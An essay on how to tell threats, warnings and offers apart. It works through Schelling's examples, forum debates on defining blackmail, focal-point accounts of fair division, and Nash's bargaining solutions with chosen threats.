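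Suppose a manufacturer pays $100 for a part that is worth $120 to it and costs the supplier $80 to make. The manufacturer says, "Cut your price by 5% by next month or we'll stop buying." If nobody else makes the part, ending the purchases would cost each side $20 a part, so the statement is a threat. If a competitor sells the same part for $95, the manufacturer saves $5 a part by leaving, so the statement is a warning. The supplier should be glad of the warning, because he can match the price and keep a customer he would otherwise lose. He would rather not have received the threat, since without it the manufacturer would have gone on paying $100.

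Being out of reach can therefore protect people from threats. Schelling observes that a racketeer can't sell protection to a customer who is never at home, and that a kidnapper can't expect a ransom if he can't contact the family. He even suggests a law that would immediately confine a kidnapped person's friends and relatives, though he concedes that the idea may be impractical. Missing a warning, by contrast, leaves people worse off. In an example from Schiller, someone steps onto a rope bridge and hears a shout from the other side: "If you try to cross the bridge it will break!" For Schiller, a warning gives the hearer information about the world, while a threat is an attempt to change the game that the speaker and hearer are playing. A threat can also pass for a warning, as when a parent who doesn't want to go to the cinema tells a child that there might then be no time for ice cream.

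A mortgage lender who says "pay or we'll repossess" is normally giving a warning, because a lender who isn't being paid does better with the house than without it. A borrower who ignores all threats, and mistakes this warning for one because of its wording, will lose his home. A landlord who says he'll evict a tenant to make room for one who pays is also giving a warning. But a landlord with no other applicants might evict anyway, to keep the tenants in his other flats paying. The eviction then benefits him only because it changes the other tenants' behaviour. A single tenant can't avoid eviction by refusing to give in, but all the tenants might if they refused together.

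Commitments cause another difficulty because they change the speaker's incentives. Once Schelling's house buyer has placed his bet, he prefers walking away to paying more than $16,000, so his refusal to pay more is no longer a threat by the second inequality. Schelling says that when the commitment comes before the message, the commitment changes the incentives and the message is in effect a warning. To count the buyer's tactic as a threat, we have to judge it by the incentives he had before he placed the bet.

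### Would you do it to a rock?

The textbook definition also gives odd results for robbers who don't mind shooting. A burglar who fears that the neighbours will hear a shot would rather leave than fire, so his "pay or I'll shoot" is a threat. But if a householder who resists could later identify him, the burglar may be safer firing, and the same words then count as a warning. The householder even benefits from hearing them, because a burglar who thought him deaf would have shot him. Such cases may be common. A commenter on *Duller blackmail definitions* says that carrying out the coercive threats people really make often does the threatener little harm.

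This burglar still differs from the mortgage lender in his reason for being there. Suppose the money is in a safe that only the householder can open. If the burglar had known that this householder would never open it for anyone, he would have gone elsewhere. Two tests proposed in the forum debates use this difference, and both depend on what the speaker planned before he made the demand.

The first test is whether the speaker would have any motive for the act if the hearer were a rock, which can't respond to anything. The second comes from a comment on *Extortion and trade negotiations*, the post in which Armstrong drew his game tree. The commenter says that a target of extortion is better off if others know he won't respond to it, because burglars then leave him alone. A potential customer, however, is better off if others know he will respond to an offer of trade, because shopkeepers would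 leave him alone too if they knew he never bought anything.

Both tests require us only to predict what the speaker would do under different beliefs about the hearer, not to judge what the hearer had a right to or what people normally do. The commenter thinks norms matter mainly where they affect that prediction. A union and a company may disagree about what decent pay is, yet agree that the workers wouldn't strike against an employer who would never give in. The strike would then be a threat whichever of them is right about pay. We can also use the tests to answer Nesov's question about the landslide. It will reach your house whether or not you respond to it, whereas an extortionist acts only because you might respond.

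Armstrong replied that this counterfactual was just another word for the default. The commenter accepted the label but thought norms were the wrong place to start in working out the default. He or she added that the relevant comparison is between different beliefs about the hearer, which is different from asking what would have happened had the speaker decided not to extort. Armstrong has a point, since the hearer is still comparing his situation with one that didn't occur. But the new default depends on facts about the speaker, which people can sometimes discover without first agreeing on what they owe each other.

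This test also settles cases where the earlier baselines conflicted. The man who wants $1,000 to pull a child out of a pond is making a threat if he would rescue the child for nothing when he knew you would never pay. If he would let the child drown, he is making an offer. Nozick's slave owner, who beats his slave every morning for reasons of his own, is also making an offer. The test therefore counts a proposal as an offer if the speaker is callous enough to cause or allow the harm anyway. This is acceptable as advice on how to respond, because a reputation for refusing does not deter such people, and the commenter would like to be able to pay somebody who will hit him anyway to hit less hard. But few people would accept it as an account of what coercion is.

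Another problem with the rock test is that we have to say how the rock behaves. Armstrong asks about an automated rock that answers every threat with "please don't, I'll offer £10". He also imagines two siblings whose mother is trapped in the desert and will die unless one of them stays to shade her. Both want to leave, and one goes first, knowing that the other will feel forced to stay. If the other were a literal rock that went on shading the mother, the first sibling would leave just as willingly, but he wouldn't leave if the rock were about to roll away. One commenter compared this to the situation of their own mother and aunt, only one of whom could marry and move away from an ageing parent. The commenter thought leaving first might be wrong, but saw it as a fait accompli, closer to theft than to blackmail.

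### A green car, a tabloid and a river

Armstrong invited forum readers to test their definitions on a set of cases, beginning with a £100 car that both sides had assumed would be black. Black paint costs £1 and green paint £150, and the buyer much prefers black. The maker then commits to painting the car green unless the buyer pays another £10.

Green paint would cost the maker £149 more than black and turn his profit into a loss. He would never use it on a car for a rock, and a buyer known to ignore such demands would get a black car for £100. By both tests and the textbook definition, this is a threat. One commenter noted that the size of the difference doesn't matter as long as green costs more. If green paint cost 50p, the maker would save money by using it, and his statement would be a warning. In another variant, he has a bucket of green paint that is about to go bad, and the nearest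 shop that sells black is a £9 drive away. Black then costs him £10 in all, which the extra £10 just covers. He may still be breaking an understanding with the buyer, as Kennaway held, but he isn't inventing a harm to be paid for avoiding it.

In the next case, the Baron tells the Countess that the *Daily Tabloid* has offered him $100,000 for her letters, but that because they are friends, she can have them for $50,000. The commenter who devised the case thought people would ordinarily still call this blackmail. By the incentive tests, it is an offer, and a generous one. If the Baron knew the Countess would never pay, he would sell to the newspaper, so a reputation for refusing would lose her the chance to save her letters. The commenter contrasts him with a Baronet who would have to pay to have the letters published. It makes sense for the Countess to commit in advance to refusing the Baronet,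 but not the Baron.

That distinction is useful to the Countess, but an extortionist can exploit it. In the third season of the television series *24*, the president's ex-wife holds evidence that would damage him. She can't credibly threaten to release it, because it would damage her more. Instead she sells it to his election opponent, who gains by publishing it unless the president withdraws from the race. Each step is a mutually beneficial exchange, and the opponent would publish even if nothing could change the president's behaviour. One commenter pointed out that the plan still depends on the president's giving in. If the ex-wife had known that he would refuse, she would have foreseen publication and her own imprisonment, and would never have sold the evidence. The test therefore has to cover the earlier steps in the chain as well as the final demand. It also has to cover a person's earlier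 decision to cultivate a taste for cruelty so that his threats will look like offers.

The last case concerns letters boarded up in a cave whose entrance is about to collapse, which would let the wind scatter them. In one version, the landowner refuses to let anyone repair the entrance unless the victim pays, even though the repair would be at no expense to him. He would allow the repair if the victim were a rock, so this is a threat. In another version, the landowner wants to divert a river for reasons unrelated to the letters, and knows that this will make the entrance collapse. If he approaches the victim beforehand and offers to give up the diversion for a price, he is offering a trade, because he would divert the river even if the victim were a rock. The commenter who called this a trade still expected most people to feel that it was extortion.

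| Proposal | What the speaker would do if the hearer were a rock | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Cut your price by 5%", with no other supplier | Go on buying at the old price | Threat |
| The same, with a cheaper supplier | Change supplier | Warning |
| "Pay your mortgage or we'll repossess" | Repossess | Warning |
| £10 more or the car will be green | Paint it black | Threat |
| $50,000 for letters that a tabloid wants | Sell them for $100,000 | Offer |
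| Payment before anyone may repair the cave | Allow the repair | Threat |
| Payment to leave the river where it is | Divert it | Offer |

### Holding out for a better price

The river case stops being clear once the parties discuss the price. Suppose diverting the river is worth $300 to the landowner, and preventing the diversion is worth $1,000 to the victim. Any payment between those figures leaves both better off than the diversion would. If the landowner turns down $400 and insists on $900, he is saying he will divert the river even though he would rather have the $400. Carrying that out would leave both worse off than the $400 deal, so by the textbook definition he is making a threat.

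Armstrong raised this problem in *Duller blackmail definitions*. He had defined blackmail as a commitment to do X unless you do Y, where X is against the speaker's interest and you would prefer that he hadn't made the commitment. Committing to publish letters unless you pay fits this definition, but so does an ordinary sale. Suppose he owns a MacGuffin (any object that somebody wants) that is worth £9 to him, and he commits to rejecting any offer of £10 or less. If he had paid £500 for it and you valued it at £1,000, holding out would seem reasonable, even though the £500 is already spent and the commitment has the same form.

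The textbook definition, like Schelling's narrow sense of "threat", covers a responder in the ultimatum game who insists on half. It even covers "I will ignore all threats", because this commits the speaker to an act that will hurt both parties if the other side goes ahead anyway.

Oscar Cunningham proposed a version of the reputation test in the same discussion. He suggested that your commitment is blackmail if it makes me wish I had committed earlier to refusing what you want, and had let you know. Armstrong replied that this definition covered every example he had come up with. The buyer of the MacGuffin wishes he had been known to refuse any price above £10, just as the Countess wishes she had been known to ignore blackmailers.

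In the widget sale, the reputation test can class the seller's demand for $17 as trade or extortion, depending on which refusal we imagine the buyer is known for, and the test doesn't determine which one to imagine. A buyer known never to buy gains $0, and compared with that reputation, the sale is a trade. A buyer known to pay anything under $20 gains about a cent, while one known never to pay more than $15 gains $5, and one known never to pay more than $11 gains $9. Compared with either of the last two, the demand looks like extortion. The hearer's preferences don't settle the question either. The commenter who proposed the test would prefer trading partners not to commit themselves to taking 90% of the gains, but would also prefer them not to commit themselves to taking 10%.

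A similar definition counts an offer as extortion if you could rationally wish you had visibly committed yourself to refusing it. A critic raised a different kind of counterexample to this one. A woman walking down the street with a purse would kick, scratch and call for help if anyone tried to take it, and this protects her. A would-be thief may wish he had made it obvious beforehand that no resistance would stop him. By this definition, the woman is extorting good behaviour from everyone around her. The critic compared her with a child who throws a tantrum on every shopping trip until he gets a toy. The payoffs have the same structure, and the main difference the critic could see is that the woman already owns the purse, while the child has no right to the toy. That explanation is plausible, but it reintroduces the moral baseline that the incentive tests were meant to avoid.

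### The Baron and the sandal

In another of Armstrong's cases, the Countess acquires the left one of a pair of winged sandals, which is nearly worthless without the right one. The Baron remembers seeing the right sandal in a small shop and hurries to buy it so that he can sell it to her at an inflated price. He has no use for a sandal, and would not have bought it if nothing he did could change her behaviour. She would rather he had left it in the shop, since she could have bought it herself.

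The rock test is too crude here, because every shopkeeper buys goods only in the hope that customers will respond. The reputation test does better, because it separates the Baron from an ordinary retailer. If shopkeepers knew that nobody would buy from them, there would be no shops, and customers would be worse off. But if the Baron knew that the Countess never bought from middlemen, he would leave the sandal where it was, and she could buy it at the shop's price. By this test, he is extorting from her and the retailer isn't extorting from anyone. Kennaway refused to call it blackmail and compared it to old English market offences such as forestalling, which meant buying up goods before they reached the market. The comparison fits well, but those offences are no longer crimes, which suggests people are unsure whether such buying wrongs anybody.

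Schelling finds the same manoeuvre possible in von Neumann and Morgenstern's house sale, where the seller will accept no less than 10 and the two buyers would pay up to 15 and 25. The lower bidder can collect as much as 5 from the higher one for staying out of the market. This profit might attract a speculator who has no use for the house. If he can visibly bind himself to pay up to 22 for it, 22 becomes his real reservation price, and the higher bidder must treat him as if he wanted to live there.

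Small changes to the sandal story alter the answer. In one version, the Baron has the god Hephaestus make a new sandal, which keeps the god too busy to take other orders for a while. The Baron has got in the Countess's way if she would have gone to Hephaestus herself, but he has done her a service if she would never have thought of it.

He then works out that the sandal has cost him 19.98 silver pieces and resolves to accept no less than 20. To bind himself, he orders his acolyte to kill his prize kangaroo if he sells for less. He would still make a profit at 19.99, so by the textbook definition he is threatening the Countess over a hundredth of a silver piece. But his costs are already sunk and he would rather sell at any price than keep the sandal, so by the same definition even refusing to sell at a loss is a threat. Any definition with that result will also class most sellers who have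 already paid for their stock as making threats.

### Blackmail without commitments

All these examples involve somebody binding himself to an act he would rather not perform. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the originators of functional decision theory, replied to Armstrong in *Duller blackmail definitions* that rational agents shouldn't need commitments, and that a definition that worked without them would be a good one. He kept the part of the test that concerns the speaker's motive. If publishing the letters would leave the blackmailer worse off, he wouldn't do it to a victim who ignored such threats, so his threat is blackmail even if he demands only an evening's conversation.

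Yudkowsky instead saw Armstrong's seller, who wants 99.9% of a civilisation's wealth for the bauble that can save it, as contesting how the gains from trade are divided. A fair price might be 50%. A buyer who could prove that he would never pay more than 10% would get the bauble for 10% from a seller who follows causal decision theory, since by then 10% is the best she can do. Yudkowsky thought that if 50% were the fair division, each side should probably refuse anything worse. He allowed that dividing gains and answering threats might turn out to be the same problem in a finished theory.

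Armstrong answered that agents without commitments can have other options that play the same role. Schelling's everyday examples include bank vaults with time locks and trucks with signs saying that the driver can't control the alarm. Similarly, the Baron leaves the letters with an acolyte who has orders to publish them unless the Countess hands over a vase. A servant breaks the vase, and the acolyte publishes the letters. An agent that chooses policies doesn't need such a device. Removing commitments from the definition therefore doesn't resolve the hard case, and Yudkowsky's treatment of the bauble depends on there being a fair price.

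Some of Yudkowsky's fiction describes a society that never gives in to threats, and one reader tried to state the criterion for what counts as a threat. On this reading, a threat is an attempt to get more than the best-coordinated rational players could get, while leaving the others with less. "I will reject any offer below half" is then not a threat, because both players can still have half. The reader still called it borderline, because an arbitrarily small change in the game could make it a threat. For instance, if the responder had contributed slightly less than the proposer to earning the money, half might be more than her share.

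Armstrong told Yudkowsky he had never seen a theory that clearly distinguished dividing the gains from trade from everything else. He asked where blackmail ends and dividing the gains begins when two agents could each have built, or not built, all sorts of things the other would like or dislike. Cunningham had by then stopped looking for the boundary, and wrote in an edit to his own proposal that the whole problem was just the division of gains from trade.

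## The view that both are disputes over dividing a surplus

Cunningham reached that conclusion in *Duller blackmail definitions* by describing a sale and a case of blackmail in the same way. In the sale, a MacGuffin is worth £9 to its owner and £1,000 to the buyer. The buyer pays £9 for it and puts another £991 on the table, as the widget's buyer did with his second $10. The two then only have to divide the £991.

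In the blackmail case, a man holds letters that incriminate both him and his victim. Keeping the letters private is worth £M to him and £N to her. Suppose he destroys them, then puts £M on the table while she puts down £N. Each has given up exactly what they gained from keeping the letters private, so both are as well off as if he had published them. They now have £M + £N to divide.

If M is 100 and N is 1,000, the table holds £1,100, and these are some of the possible outcomes:

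| | Holder's share | Victim's share |
|---|---|---|
| **He publishes the letters** | £0 | £0 |
| **He destroys them and she pays nothing** | £100 | £1,000 |
| **He destroys them and she pays £300** | £400 | £700 |
| **He destroys them and she pays £450** | £550 | £550 |

Cunningham thinks the second case feels more like blackmail because it has an obvious division, in which each takes back what they put down. Under that division the holder destroys the letters without asking for anything, so if he asks for money, he is greedily asking for more than his share. No division of the £991 is as obvious.

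He advises always demanding a fair share, meaning roughly whatever division is the focal point. The victim's fair share is at least £N (Cunningham writes £M, apparently by mistake), and she can get it only by refusing to pay. A buyer following the same advice turns down a price that leaves him too little, so refusing blackmail and refusing an unfair price are the same act.

This would also repair the reputation test, which didn't specify what we should imagine the buyer is known for refusing. If Cunningham is right, we should imagine a buyer who is known for refusing to take less than his fair share. If that share is half the surplus, a seller who wants $17 for the widget is asking for $2 too much.

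### What rejecting an ultimatum feels like

The commenter wedrifid made a similar proposal about psychology, that calling something extortion is what deciding to reject an offer in an ultimatum game feels like from the inside. Wedrifid described this as about two-thirds serious. Nesov called it "a satisfactory reduction" and preferred it to his own 2010 account, in which "blackmail" was the feeling that one shouldn't cooperate. In the ultimatum game, "not cooperating" specifically means rejecting the split. The comparison also explains why people keep appealing to the status quo, since they need some way to judge whether a split is fair.

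This account only loosely matches how people use the word "extortion". Wedrifid conceded that some people comply with demands they call extortion, as the bank teller presumably did. A buyer who walks away from a $19.99 widget will probably call the seller greedy rather than an extortionist.

The size of the shares causes more trouble for this view. A responder normally rejects a split because her share is too small, but a holder who demands £300 leaves his victim £700 out of £1,100, or about 64%. It would be odd to reject 64% as unfair, yet the demand is plainly blackmail. If a fair share meant an equal one, the victim ought to pay £450, and a blackmailer who asked for only £300 would be generous. In general, an equal split has the victim paying (N − M)/2, so if publication would hurt the holder more than the victim, he would have to pay her to let him burn the letters.

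The reduction therefore works only if the fair division of the £1,100 is £100 and £1,000. The structure of the ultimatum game is the same whichever division the players think fair, which counts against Nesov's view that the game captures fairness through its structure. Wedrifid was more careful and called the distinction between extortion and acceptable bargaining arbitrary, though not as a criticism. Some problems need an arbitrator, and established norms and obvious focal points can serve as one.

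### Why paying nothing stands out

Schelling wrote that a bargaining range has "no resting place". A focal point gives the parties an outcome to settle on. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* quotes his definition, which is based on each person's expectation of "what the other expects him to be expected to do".

The economist David Friedman, in *A Positive Account of Rights*, uses the idea to explain why people resist small extortions. In his example, your neighbour says he will dump his trash over your fence every week unless you pay him $5. Dealing with the trash would take $10 or $20 worth of your time, and getting the authorities to act would cost more than that. Friedman predicts you will tell him to go to hell, and will spend well over $5 a week on making him stop.

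His explanation is that neither of you has reason to believe what the other says about how firmly he will hold out, so you can settle only on an outcome that you both see as unique. Of the two outcomes, only paying nothing is unique in this way. Your refusal is believable because paying the $5 would leave no clear limit on the next demand. The neighbour can't make the same argument for insisting on exactly $5.

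Friedman applies the same reasoning to two bank robbers who must divide their loot before the police arrive. Each thinks he did more than half the work, but they split the loot evenly because any other division would invite more haggling. This supports Cunningham's claim that one principle covers both kinds of case. The focal point is that nobody pays in the trash and letters cases, and an equal split in the loot case.

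Even if a price of $17 departs from a focal point just as a demand for $5 does, haggling feels much more acceptable. One reason may be that anyone can recognise "nobody pays" without knowing how much the letters matter to either party. But to find the midpoint for the MacGuffin, £504.50, the parties have to know both the £9 and the £1,000, and each has a motive to misstate their own figure. So a seller who asks for £700 may not be departing from any division the buyer can see.

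A commenter called Emile noticed a related difference, which is that publishing letters is a yes-or-no choice, while prices run along a continuum from least to most "blackmailish", so no particular price is an obvious transgression. Emile knew of no satisfying solution for bargaining without focal points except a race to commit first.

People can also create focal points by making agreements. In *A Positive Account of Property Rights* (1994), Friedman describes a man with an axe who cuts down a tree shading your orchard in return for a promised bushel of apples, which you then refuse to hand over. He has no more physical power over you than before, but his threat to cut down the orchard is now more credible because he is trying to restore a division you both accepted. Before the agreement, the same demand would have been an attempt to move you away from an accepted division.

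Friedman's account explains Armstrong's green car example, since the maker's demand for another £10 departs from what the two had agreed. It supports Kennaway's verdict on the case without assuming anything about what people morally owe each other.

Custom can have the same effect. In one case from *semi open thread blackmail*, Armstrong's collection of test cases, a couple splits the laundry and the dishes, and laundry is more work. If it is unclear who does which today, "If you do the dishes, I'll do the laundry" is an ordinary offer. But if the speaker always does the laundry and only the dishes are in question, the commenter who devised the case regards "Unless you do the dishes, I won't do the laundry" as blackmail. The proposed division of work is the same in both versions, but the couple's expectations are different.

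Someone replied that the second version is closer to theft, because the speaker would enjoy skipping the laundry for its own sake. The second version isn't a threat under the incentive tests, but the focal-point account better matches how the other partner would probably feel.

SilasBarta, another commenter, extended Cunningham's point to future dealings, saying that a demand seems like blackmail when giving in would move the focal point against you. This matches Friedman's worry about the next demand. But the effect on future dealings can't be the whole difference between blackmail and trade. When someone suggested that blackmail is special because the blackmailer can come back for more, Armstrong answered that it is still blackmail if the blackmailer hands over the letters for the money. And having more MacGuffins to sell doesn't make a seller a blackmailer.

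### The baseline returns

Armstrong had hoped to find a difference between threats and offers that didn't involve a disagreement point. Cunningham's argument doesn't provide one. The £1,100 is a surplus only if the holder will publish when the talks fail. If he had no hope of being paid, he would leave the letters in a drawer. Compared with that outcome, destroying them gives neither person anything new, and a payment of £300 just moves money from her to him, so the surplus is zero.

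In Cunningham's arithmetic, publication is therefore the fallback, as if the holder had already made his threat credible. "Nobody pays" is then the focal point, largely because it leaves both people where they would have been if the holder had kept quiet. So that baseline still matters, but it now determines which division is fair.

Cunningham's account still improves on the single default, which Nesov had complained was out of reach by the time the victim had to answer. Cunningham uses two outcomes instead. Refusal may lead to publication, but the victim should insist that the holder destroy the letters for nothing. He can still agree to that after making his demand, so she isn't basing her decision on a situation that can no longer occur.

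This view requires a strange notion of surplus. If the holder finds worse letters, and N rises from £1,000 to £5,000, the surplus grows by £4,000 although nobody has gained anything. Cunningham seems to have sensed this, since he put "gains from trade" in quotation marks when discussing the letters. It also gives force to Armstrong's question about where aggressive negotiation ends and dividing the gains begins, because on this view every harmful thing the parties might build and use adds to the gains they have to divide.

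Shortly afterwards, in *Gains from trade*, Armstrong concluded that the default, or status quo, most clearly separates threats from offers. He left open how to establish the default, and allowed that there might be a deeper way to tell threats from promises, in which case the default would be the point between them.

An earlier version of the focal-point idea ran into a similar difficulty. In the discussion of *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, the commenter Larks suggested that we call something blackmail when a focal point already exists and someone threatens to push us below it. Moral outrage then works as a commitment to punish them. Larks thought the focal point in ordinary life is doing nothing, since most people have no dealings with one another, but that it can change, as when a child is drowning.

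One reply was that "Schelling point" is ill-defined and far from formally understood. The answer was that explaining Schelling points would also explain blackmail, whereas explaining blackmail in some other way wouldn't explain Schelling points. That is a good reason to start with Schelling points, but it doesn't identify them in a disputed case.

Friedman shows how much the focal point depends on the people involved. Suppose his two robbers come from a society of utilitarians, who believe that a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and one robber is twice as rich as the other. To them the obvious division is an equal split of utility, which gives the richer man two-thirds of the money. Friedman infers that violent conflict is especially likely where cultures meet, since the two sides may see different focal points. Striking firefighters and their city may also see different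 focal points, and each may sincerely believe that the other is extorting from them.

Armstrong's river case has two focal points, even for people who share a culture. One is a payment of $650, which splits the $700 surplus equally when the landowner has $300 at stake and the victim has $1,000. One commenter in Armstrong's thread said that a payment in this case could be exactly what an equal split of the gains looks like. The other focal point is zero, which the victim may think is the obvious payment for not having her letters blown across the countryside.

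### A bauble for 99.9% of a civilisation

In Armstrong's example, a seller owns a bauble that is the only thing that can save a civilisation. This is the hardest case for the view that dividing a surplus is milder than extortion. The seller tells the buyers they are free to refuse, but at the seller's price, about 0.1% of the civilisation's people will survive.

Armstrong used the case to argue that the difference between blackmail and a hard sale is "more a question of degree than of kind", as we should expect if both are disputes over shares. A widget seller who asks for $19.99 is also demanding 99.9% of the surplus. The buyers of the bauble can object to its price on the same grounds, with far more at stake.

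Yudkowsky, who also saw the bauble as a dispute over dividing gains, said that nobody had yet solved the general problem of finding a good focal point for a fair division. His figure of 50% was a supposition based on the seller's negligible cost. But if a price of 99.9% leaves one person in a thousand alive, a price of 50% presumably leaves half of them dead. The equal split may be a focal point here without being fair, since many people would call that price extortion too and say that the fair price is next to nothing when the owner's cost is negligible.

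He left open whether fair division and blackmail are really one problem, but noted that in both, whoever commits first can exploit an agent that follows causal decision theory. But a better decision theory alone would not determine how the surplus is divided. Wedrifid pointed out that if causal agents trade with policy-choosing agents, and everyone has perfect commitment devices, the causal agents end up with the worst trades still worth making. When two policy-choosing agents race to commit, the bargaining problem is largely unchanged.

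### The missing account of a fair share

Anyone who accepts Cunningham's reduction no longer needs a definition of a threat. An agent that insists on its fair share might use that one rule to buy the widget at $15, refuse it at $19.99 and pay nothing for the letters. It doesn't have to decide first whether it is facing a trader or an extortionist, but it does have to know what its fair share is every time.

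In his later post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky argues that a player should sometimes refuse a bargain even though accepting it would leave her better off. In his example, two players face four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, they get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Cooperating throughout earns them 12 each, and defecting throughout earns them 8 each. One player will agree only to a plan in which he defects once while the other always cooperates, which gives him 14 and her 9. Accepting would get her 9 instead of 8, but if she would accept, anyone who could predict this would offer her only this bargain.

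Yudkowsky's general rule assumes a "magical" definition of the fair outcome, which he calls N. An agent should do worse than N only if its opponent also does worse than N. A similar condition applies when bargaining fails. He notes that the rule precludes giving in to blackmail. This is true of the letters if the fair outcome is that nobody pays, because any payment then leaves the victim worse off than N and the holder better off. But if the fair outcome is an equal split of the £1,100, the rule allows the victim to pay up to £450. The rule therefore forbids paying only if N already includes the judgment that the victim owes nothing.

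Yudkowsky admits that there is no canonical way to split utilities evenly, because they have no common scale. Cunningham avoided the problem by counting in pounds. Armstrong's *Gains from trade* shows what can go wrong without money. In his example, a republic that spans the galaxy meets a slug that may or may not own one leaf. The default is clear, because each keeps what it has if they don't trade. But if we scale their preferences so that both count equally, a sizeable fraction of the galaxy's production goes towards satisfying the slug. Armstrong thought the powerful party would never accept this. Formal theories of bargaining offer several other ways to divide a surplus, which give different results.

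Parties that agree on a default and a rule for dividing the surplus can still exploit each other. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable*, a follow-up to *Gains from trade*, argues that a party can gain by lying about its preferences even when the default is fixed from outside. If the owner of the MacGuffin, who values it at £9, convinces the buyer that he values it at £500, the price that splits the surplus equally rises from £504.50 to £750.

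## Whether the power to harm should count in a bargain

Cunningham had a surplus to divide in the letters case only because he took publication as the fallback. The formal theory of bargaining gives exact prices, but they also depend on the fallback. In 1950 John Nash, who founded the modern theory, took the fallback as given. In 1953 he let each side choose the threat that sets it, and under that rule people profit from being able to do harm.

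### A given fallback

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much each of two rational people should expect to gain from a chance to bargain. He measured their gains from a fixed disagreement point, and he required the solution to meet these conditions:

- No other available agreement is better for both.
- If the two would settle on a particular agreement, they would still settle on it after ruling out some of the others.
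- If their situations are symmetric, they gain equally.

Utility has no natural scale, so the solution also has to stay the same if we multiply all of one person's utilities by a positive number. Suppose an agreement gives the parties utilities *a* and *b*, and failing to agree gives them *a*₀ and *b*₀. Under the only rule that satisfies all these conditions, the parties choose the agreement with the largest product (*a* − *a*₀)(*b* − *b*₀).

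The proof starts by scaling each person's gains so that the agreement with the largest product gives each a gain of 1. No available agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because mixing a small chance of it into the first agreement would push the product above 1. So all the available agreements fit inside a large square that treats the two people symmetrically and has one edge on the line where gains add up to 2. If everything in that square were available, the parties would settle on a gain of 1 each, since no other symmetric point is as good. Removing the unavailable parts of the square doesn't change their choice.

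In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his own scale and Jack gains 5 on his, and the product of their gains, 60, is the largest of any trade. If we multiplied Jack's numbers by ten, every product would be ten times larger, so the same trade would still have the largest. The rule therefore works without the common scale of utility that Yudkowsky found missing.

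When the parties can pay each other in money, the rule gives them equal profits. The product of their profits is 25 if the widget sells for $15 and 21 if it sells for $17.

Nash restricted this theory to cases in which neither person can affect the other's welfare without the other's consent. It therefore covers two strangers in a shop but not a robber and his victim.

### Chosen threats

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to cases where threats can play a role. *Cooperative strategic games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) explains how the extension works when the parties can pay each other. Each side first declares what it will do if the talks fail. The payoffs from carrying out both threats become the disagreement point. The parties then do whatever earns them the most in total and split the gain over the disagreement point equally.

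Let *S* be the largest possible total, and suppose that the threats would leave A with *a*₀ and B with *b*₀. A then receives

*a*₀ + (*S* − *a*₀ − *b*₀)/2 = (*S* + *a*₀ − *b*₀)/2.

Neither side's threat changes *S*, so A wants the difference *a*₀ − *b*₀ to be as large as possible and B wants it as small as possible. Choosing threats is therefore a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. John von Neumann proved that such a game has a value *v*, which here means that A can keep the average difference from falling below *v* and B can keep it from rising above *v*. A then receives (*S* + *v*)/2 and B receives (*S* − *v*)/2.

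Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple test case. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500, and she threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000.

Alice and Bob have the largest total, $20,000, if she doesn't press the button. If the fallback is the status quo, there is no surplus to share and Bob pays nothing. If each side chooses a threat, Alice looks at how much more money she would have than Bob. The difference is zero if she doesn't press and $9,500 if she does, so *v* is $9,500. She ends up with (20,000 + 9,500)/2 = $14,750, and Bob keeps $5,250. He has paid her $4,750, more than the $1,000 she demanded, although she never presses the button.

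In general, if pressing would cost Bob *h* and Alice *c*, he pays (*h* − *c*)/2, or nothing if *c* is larger than *h*. If *h* is £1,000 and *c* is £100, he pays £450, as in the letters case, so an equal split of Cunningham's surplus is Nash's 1953 solution.

In this formula, how much the threatener would suffer matters, because her own loss weakens her fallback. If pressing cost Alice $5,000, Bob would pay only $2,500. A man who threatens to shoot himself and ruin your new suit would get nothing, since he would lose more than you would. Schelling, by contrast, held that the threatener's loss doesn't matter if the victim believes the threat.

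Bob can also lower the price with a threat of his own. In another version of Baumann's case, Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. Pressing it would narrow the difference between them by $1,000. If we allow Bob to go into debt, *v* falls to $8,500 and his payment to $4,250.

### Withholding a good and doing harm

The same formula gives a much less objectionable result for the widget. If gains are counted from the moment the parties meet, the most they can gain in total is $10. The seller's best threat is to keep the widget and the buyer's is to keep his money. If they carry out these threats, neither gains anything, so *v* is zero, each side gets $5 and the price is $15.

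However, the formula uses only the payoffs, which don't show whether an act withholds a good or does harm. Kohlberg and Neyman apply it to an official who can grant or refuse a building permit and has no stake in the decision. Suppose the permit is worth $1,000 to the applicant, and compare the official with a vandal who can smash a $1,000 window without losing anything himself.

| | Payoff to the official or vandal | Payoff to the applicant or window owner |
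|---|---|---|
| **Official grants the permit, or vandal leaves the window alone** | $0 | $1,000 |
| **Official refuses the permit, or vandal smashes the window** | $0 | $0 |

Both can collect $500, and so can a seller whose widget is useless to her but worth $1,000 to her customer. A moral baseline would separate the seller from the other two, but it would have to come from outside the theory.

Under the formula, a single price can also reflect both kinds of power. Suppose the widget seller could break the buyer's $21 window at a cost of $1 to herself. Her best threat is now to keep the widget and break the window, which makes *v* equal to $20. The formula gives her a gain of (10 + 20)/2 = $15, so she charges $25 for a widget that the buyer values at $20. Paying leaves him $5 worse off than if he had never met her.

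Some conduct is hard to classify as withholding or harming. In another of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, two firms each choose between two technologies. One firm earns nothing whatever they choose, while the other earns an average of 2 if their technologies match and nothing if they don't. The first firm could halve the second's expected profit by choosing at random, and the solution gives the first firm 0.5 for cooperating. Choosing at random could count as either sabotage or a refusal to help.

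### In favour of counting threats

Kohlberg and Neyman use the solution to estimate in advance what a position is worth, which doesn't require approving of the payments. They suggest that knowing how much an official could extract would help in designing penalties for bribery. In one of their models, a regulator must approve or reject a large number of equally valuable projects together. A single regulator can expect about a quarter of the projects' total value. Two regulators can expect about 42% between them if both must approve, but only a twelfth if either one's approval is enough. This is a good argument for letting applicants choose between offices, and we couldn't make it with a theory that left out the power to refuse.

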